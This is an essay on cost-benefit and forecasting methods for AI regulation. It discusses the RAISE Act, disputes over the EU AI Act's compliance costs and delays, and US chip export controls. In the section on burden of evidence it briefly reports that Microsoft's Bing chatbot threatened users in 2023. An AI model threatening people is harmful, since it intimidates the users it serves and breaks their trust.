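In the baseline case, the best spending level is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across the simulations, the best level averages 8.1 percent of GDP, and it is at least 1 percent, or roughly $290 billion a year in the United States, in 65 percent of them. These results exclude any value placed on future generations. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk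 of about 0.3 percent.

In 33 percent of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones derives an approximate condition for this:

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a full year of GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years, and $W$ is the expected loss from the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, $W$ is 0.6, because the lives at stake are worth about 120 years of income and the removable risk is half of 1 percent. The product $\xi T W$ is $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

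This condition is a break-even test. With the other baseline values, spending a year of GDP on safety would have to eliminate about a sixth of the removable risk for any spending to make sense. Jones varies this share widely because nobody has measured it. The model gives a good reason to look for effective safety measures, but it cannot show that a reporting law is one of them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) reaches an even stronger conclusion, that with an extinction risk of only 1 percent, society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid extinction. It also concludes that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. But the calculation assumes that the payments would make a good outcome certain. No law or research program on offer comes close to doing that, so the 10 percent is the value of complete safety, and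 we can infer little from it about what a partial measure is worth.

### Who has to prove what

Bardach imagines critics complaining, "You have no evidence this will work." The analyst can answer that they have no evidence it won't. Both are right, but Bardach still places the burden of justification on the person who recommends the policy. That person doesn't have to prove the policy will work, only to show that good enough results are likely enough to justify the known costs and risks.

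Many opponents of AI safety laws want more evidence than this. In 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches.

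Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses. For process rules, such as registration and incident reporting, they think weak evidence is a reason to act, because these rules produce the missing information. The RAISE Act consists mostly of process rules.

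This argument implies that an analyst should count better decisions later as a benefit of a reporting duty. If the reports led to such decisions, the duty could be worth its cost even if it never directly prevented an accident. But information has this value only if someone can use it, and Governor Hochul did not announce the first full-time hire at New York's oversight office until September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for paperwork but not for every process rule. Illinois, for instance, passed a law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

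After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they took a broader view of evidence. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), says that policymakers should consider modeling, simulations and historical cases as well as harms that have already occurred. New York's legislature repeated one of the report's principles almost word for word in its findings.

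### The case against speculative benefits

Critics can accept all this and still object that a law imposes real costs for speculative benefits. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to rely on existing regulation until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

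The objection is strongest when the money has a good alternative use. At $10 million per life, a law that costs $50 million a year has to save an average of five lives a year to do as well as an ordinary safety rule whose benefits just equal its costs. Advocates of ordinary rules can often point to accident statistics. If advocates of AI laws only have to describe a terrible enough disaster, even proposals that would do nothing will win every comparison.

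That is a good reason to demand a convincing account of how a law would prevent harm, but not to count uncertain benefits as zero. A government that did so could never prepare for a disaster it had not already suffered. The costs are also less certain than the objection implies, because the highest of Rinehart's estimates for later years is nearly six times the lowest. Free-market analysts also disagree among themselves. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Rinehart's colleague John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

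### If AI does the compliance work

Cost, the other half of the break-even ratio, may fall as AI improves. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running safety tests, compiling transparency reports and notifying regulators of incidents. If automation cut the cost of the illustrative law from $50 million to $5 million, the law would break even by lowering the probability of a $1 billion disaster by 0.5 percentage points instead of 5.

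O'Keefe and Frazier propose that legislatures write "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early and help small firms, which find fixed costs harder to bear. They acknowledge that some costs would remain, such as those of redesigning a product or giving up a profitable use of resources.

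A trigger has a drawback, because the law prevents no harm until it takes effect, and the AI progress that makes compliance cheap may also make models more dangerous. Automating compliance could also reduce its benefits. Writing a risk assessment can make engineers notice a problem, which won't happen if an AI system writes it and nobody reads it. For the RAISE Act, a trigger would save little money anyway, since Rinehart's figures for compliance hours already imply a modest cost. Triggers seem more useful for expensive requirements such as extensive testing.

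### When nobody knows the probabilities

Casper and colleagues also quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, no analyst can complete Bardach's third step with a number. For problems of this kind, such as climate change, Bardach suggests describing many possible futures and looking for a policy that meets minimum requirements in all or nearly all of them, even if it is the best in none. The aim is to keep the largest possible *regret* small, meaning the gap between a policy's outcome and the outcome of the best policy for that future.

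Here is an invented example. Each cell gives the cost of the policy plus the remaining damage, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | AI proves safe | Early warnings prevent most damage | Only strict controls help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting law | 0.5 | 40.5 | 100.5 |
| Strict licensing | 20 | 30 | 30 |

If the analyst considers only the first two futures, the reporting law is the best choice. Its largest regret is $10.5 billion, compared with $20 billion for licensing and $70 billion for no law. Adding the third future raises the reporting law's largest regret to $70.5 billion, which makes licensing the best choice. The method doesn't require probabilities, but the result depends on which futures the analyst includes. One extreme future can determine the choice, just as an extreme loss can when the analyst uses the break-even ratio.

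*AI & Policy 1/3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written when governments had done little about transformative AI, argues that few people can identify specific rules with reliably good long-term effects, because the details of how such AI will develop are so unclear. It therefore recommends that governments concentrate on institutions that can adapt, with expert staff, regular reviews and checks on their power. One model is Britain's Climate Change Act, which sets carbon targets without specifying how to meet them.

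The author is only moderately certain of this conclusion and admits to a possible bias from having more experience with institutions than with other areas of policy. The post also lists serious objections, including that governments may design the wrong institutions and that slower decisions in a careful country may let a less careful one develop the technology first. Following the post's advice requires a forecast about how future officials will behave instead of one about AI. That forecast is somewhat easier because governments have long experience with regulators.

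By this standard the RAISE Act is partly flexible. From 2028 the oversight office must report every year and may recommend changes to the law. But the act fixes its thresholds at $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for revising such thresholds as the technology changes. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until someone updates it.

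## Guarding against optimism and foreseeing reactions

Every projection depends on someone's judgment of how well a rule will work, and that person often wants the rule to succeed. Bardach leaves room for optimism because great ventures need it, and even a small government program is a great venture in the sense that it can affect many lives. But too much optimism is an ethical problem, because the harm from analysts' mistakes usually falls on the people who live under the policy rather than on the analysts. Bardach therefore wants analysts to ask what harm would result if people followed their advice and it was wrong, and who would suffer it.

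In practice, Bardach's advice leans toward pessimism, because most of the exercises in this part of the book involve looking for ways a policy could disappoint. But he asks for realistic stories of failure, and an analyst can imagine a failure without calling it likely. The ethical question also applies to advice against acting. If an analyst exaggerates the weaknesses of an AI safety law and legislators drop it, other people will suffer any accidents it would have prevented. His advice works best as a correction for wishful thinking, including that of people who hope a policy will fail.

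### Failure scenarios and side effects

A *failure scenario* is a concrete story, told from a point in the future, of how a policy came to fail. Bardach writes these stories in the future perfect, saying that five years from now the program *will have failed because* something specific happened. In this tense the writer states the failure as a fact and so has to supply a cause. Readers can agree that a program "may face implementation problems" without learning how it might fail.

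In one of Bardach's scenarios, a government pays for research into fish protein concentrate, a cheap and nutritious food additive. Five years later, the Food and Drug Administration has permanently stalled the additive because it does not fit the agency's routines for reviewing food. In another scenario, a program for very poor rural counties succeeds, so politicians extend it to many urban counties that need it less and spread the money too thin.

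To find such stories, Bardach suggests starting from a list of common failures and imagining how each might come about:

- long delays
- people the program was not meant for capturing its benefits
- excessive budgetary or administrative costs
- scandals over fraud, waste or abuse
- rules so complicated that citizens and program managers don't know what they require

A policy can also do harm while achieving its aim. Bardach objects to calling such harms "unanticipated consequences", because analysts can anticipate many of them. Regulators may drift into overregulation, especially when the people who pay for it don't notice the cost. Bardach's example is a bumper standard that adds $25 to the price of a car but barely improves its safety. Strict rules can also push people toward something more dangerous. Some observers think nuclear safety rules did this by encouraging the use of coal. Firms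 sometimes lobby for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. A large AI developer that already pays for extensive testing might gain from a law that forces every competitor to do the same.

### The forecast for the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so enough time has passed to compare the forecast with what happened. The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or AI used as a safety component in a machine.

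The forecast began with the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two partners conducted in late 2020. It estimated the cost of compliance for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Complying would take about 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, or €10,977, plus €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data. The total was €29,277, or 17 percent of the system's development cost.

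CEPS and its partners then assumed that firms already did some of this work, which lowered the average cost to €18,629 by 2025, and that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. These assumptions gave a total cost of €347 million to €726 million in 2025, depending on the growth of AI investment.

The European Commission's own estimates were lower. It arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, leaving out the work of making a system accurate because a firm has to do that anyway to sell a working product. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, assuming that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. Proving compliance could cost another 2 to 5 percent of investment in those high-risk systems.

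According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Commission's internal reviewers rejected the first draft, partly because it was unclear whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. They approved the second draft but complained that it still did not clearly justify its cost levels or give their sources. The draft's table of benefits lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, more trust, higher uptake and more beneficial applications, but quantifies none of them.

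### The dispute over €31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry, soon published a far higher figure. Mueller also warned, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000.

Mueller's total apparently came from the same supporting study. One of its tables shows the cost if the law covered every AI system and no firm already did any of the work. Adding up the higher estimates for 2021 to 2025 gives €31.3 billion:

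| Assumptions | Cost in 2025 | Cost from 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, no credit for existing practice | €11.4 billion | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, with credit for existing practice | €7.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of systems, with credit for existing practice | €0.7 billion | €2.4 billion |

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the think tank CEPS, replied that Mueller had ignored both adjustments and "grossly exaggerated" the cost. The table shows that the share of systems covered matters much more than existing practice. CEPS was right about that share, since the main duties never applied to all AI. Mueller had also counted whole sectors such as education as high-risk, when the proposal listed only particular uses within them.

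But nobody knew the true share, as the supporting study acknowledges. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10 percent assumption because the law defined high-risk systems so broadly. If the share were 30 percent, the study's total would triple.

A provider of high-risk AI needs a *quality management system*, a set of documented procedures for making sure that its products meet the requirements. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, and Mueller seems to have reached the €400,000 by adding the two highest figures. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff explain that they left this cost out because most companies making AI already have such a system, so including it would be "misleading".

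Both sides made assumptions about the base case. The Commission's assumption is doubtful for small firms, which are less likely to have a quality management system, according to the supporting study. The study's higher estimate implies about 39,000 high-risk systems in 2025. If a tenth of them came from firms that each had to set up quality management for a single product, the setup would cost those firms €750 million to €1.3 billion in total. That is more than the €726 million the study projects for all other compliance work that year. The €31 billion doesn't appear to include this cost either.

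*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* adds that the Commission had excluded some costs counted in its own supporting study, an exclusion Mueller apparently missed. Despite these corrections, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, was still using a high figure of €31 billion in March 2026, in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

### What happened to the act

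Both sides were arguing about a law that then changed. The Council, which represents EU governments, and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A forecast based on an average system costing €170,000 was of little use for these models, though they became central to the debate about AI.

The second surprise was the lack of technical standards. The act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy, and relies on European standards bodies to specify how companies can meet them. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published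 the first official standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

Most high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published a law postponing them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament approved its position on June 16, the Council followed on June 29, and the law is dated July 8. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law would enter into force three days after its publication on July 24. The regulation attributes a "heavier than expected" burden to late standards and slow preparations by national governments.

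The European Commission expected to save about as much by amending the AI Act as it had originally forecast the act's high-risk duties would cost in total. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) claims savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Niestadt (2026), in a parliamentary briefing also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the maximum at €429.5 million a year.

Dropping a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI would save €222.75 million, more than half of the maximum. That duty covered all providers and users of AI systems, although the 2021 summary had said businesses without high-risk AI would have no mandatory costs. The final law keeps a softer version of the duty, so the actual saving may be smaller. The delay would save another €68 million to €204 million, but it also postpones whatever protection the duties would provide.

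The Commission described the expected effects of the amendments in a staff paper but skipped a formal impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and left no options worth comparing. Yet it had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, and the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead. An outcomes matrix could have compared these two options with keeping the original date.

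### A scenario that came half true

One of Bardach's failure scenarios, published in 2012, concerns a health or safety program that lacks the technical knowledge to write sound standards. Five years later, symbolic politics, corruption, capture by industry or excessive zeal will have filled the gap. The AI Act fits the scenario well in that its standards were missing five years after the proposal. The prediction about what fills the gap fits less well, because lawmakers mostly responded by waiting. It is also unclear how much of the delay came from missing knowledge and how much from slow committees.

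An analyst could have written the failure scenario in 2021 from the Commission's own supporting study. The study warns that AI had no widely accepted standards and that the bodies meant to certify systems lacked the expertise to test them. It calls estimating the one-off costs for the EU economy "almost futile" until someone defined the requirements and tests. From these caveats, the analyst could have predicted that by August 2026 the duties would have been postponed because nobody had agreed how to test a high-risk system. The Commission could then have planned for late standards from the start.

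Others saw the problem later. *Making digital regulation work*, written before the postponement, calls the timetable unrealistic and recommends at least 12 more months. It notes that companies can need 6 to 12 months to adopt a single standard, and that about 35 were planned. But even this paper was too optimistic, because it predicted that most standards would be ready by early 2026.

The same exercise is useful for the new dates. By December 2027, the duties could have started without most of the standards in place, or lawmakers could have postponed the duties again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gained time. That seems harsh, since firms do need standards, but the extra time will help only if the standards bodies work much faster than they have so far.

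### The other guy's shoes

A policy can also fail because people adapt to it. To foresee this, Bardach suggests the *other-guy's-shoes heuristic*, in which the analyst imagines being in each affected party's position, works out what that party would do, and then asks how the others would respond.

Bardach's example is a law that gives workers the right to know which chemicals they have been exposed to and to see the health records their employer keeps. A worker might use this information to demand higher pay or better protective equipment, to quit, or to sue. An employer who expects this might stop keeping any records the law does not require, or let doctors run only selected tests, which could leave workers with less information than before. Reactions can also help. When US regulators made banks responsible for defective goods bought on credit, banks protested that they did not want to repair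 toasters. But a bank could hire repair specialists or avoid buying debts from unreliable shops.

The obvious reaction to the AI Act is to stay out of the high-risk category, which a company could do by narrowing what its product does or dropping it. The supporting study notes that firms will do this, so the amount of high-risk AI will depend partly on the law, but its calculation still uses a fixed share of 10 percent. If many firms changed their products, compliance would cost less than forecast, but Europeans would lose some useful systems.

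### Chip export controls

US controls on AI chips are a harder test because the other side is trying to get around them. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The way around this is easy to see from a Chinese lab's position, because the lab needs computing power and can rent it from a data center in another country without importing chips.

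Dohmen, Feldgoise and colleagues described this gap in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* in May 2023. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that Chinese AI companies were already renting restricted chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department said it was concerned about the gap and asked for comments. A rule aimed at the gap took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

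The reactions to this rule are still forecasts. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access. This suggests that rented chips had been very valuable to the lab, but it may keep some access. A data center owner might keep its Chinese business just below the level that counts as significant, or accept customers who hide behind intermediaries. A lab might also switch to Chinese chips, or save computing power by training its models on the answers of American ones. The US government could respond to each move with another rule.

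An analyst can use the heuristic to identify these moves, but not to tell how large their effects will be. That requires estimates of quantities such as the cost of hiding a customer or the performance lost by switching chips. A control might slow Chinese labs down even if they can get around it, so a workaround doesn't prove that the control failed.

### How far benefits shrink in practice

Imagining failures and reactions helps an analyst lower an optimistic forecast, but it doesn't help them decide by how much. Retrospective studies find no general tendency to underestimate the costs of regulation, but the evidence on benefits is less reassuring.

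*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined nudges, which are small changes, like a clearer letter or a reminder, meant to get more people to do something such as join a program. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that run such trials with government agencies, nudges still raised take-up, but by an average of 1.4 points, about a sixth as much.

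DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials. A small trial usually reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, and journals prefer significant results. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudges tested. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the results, most forecasters overestimated the effects in the government trials, but experienced nudge practitioners were close.

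Dividing the expected benefits of an AI rule by six would be a mistake, because there is no collection of published trials of AI rules that journals could have skewed toward successes, and a law backed by fines works differently from a letter. Nudge units can count how many people respond, but a law meant to prevent rare disasters may run for decades without a clear result, so the people who administer it have little chance to learn from their errors. For such laws, break-even analysis remains more useful than a standard discount. Where AI rules resemble older ones, as with incident reporting or product testing, an analyst can at least ask the people who ran the older programs what those programs achieved.
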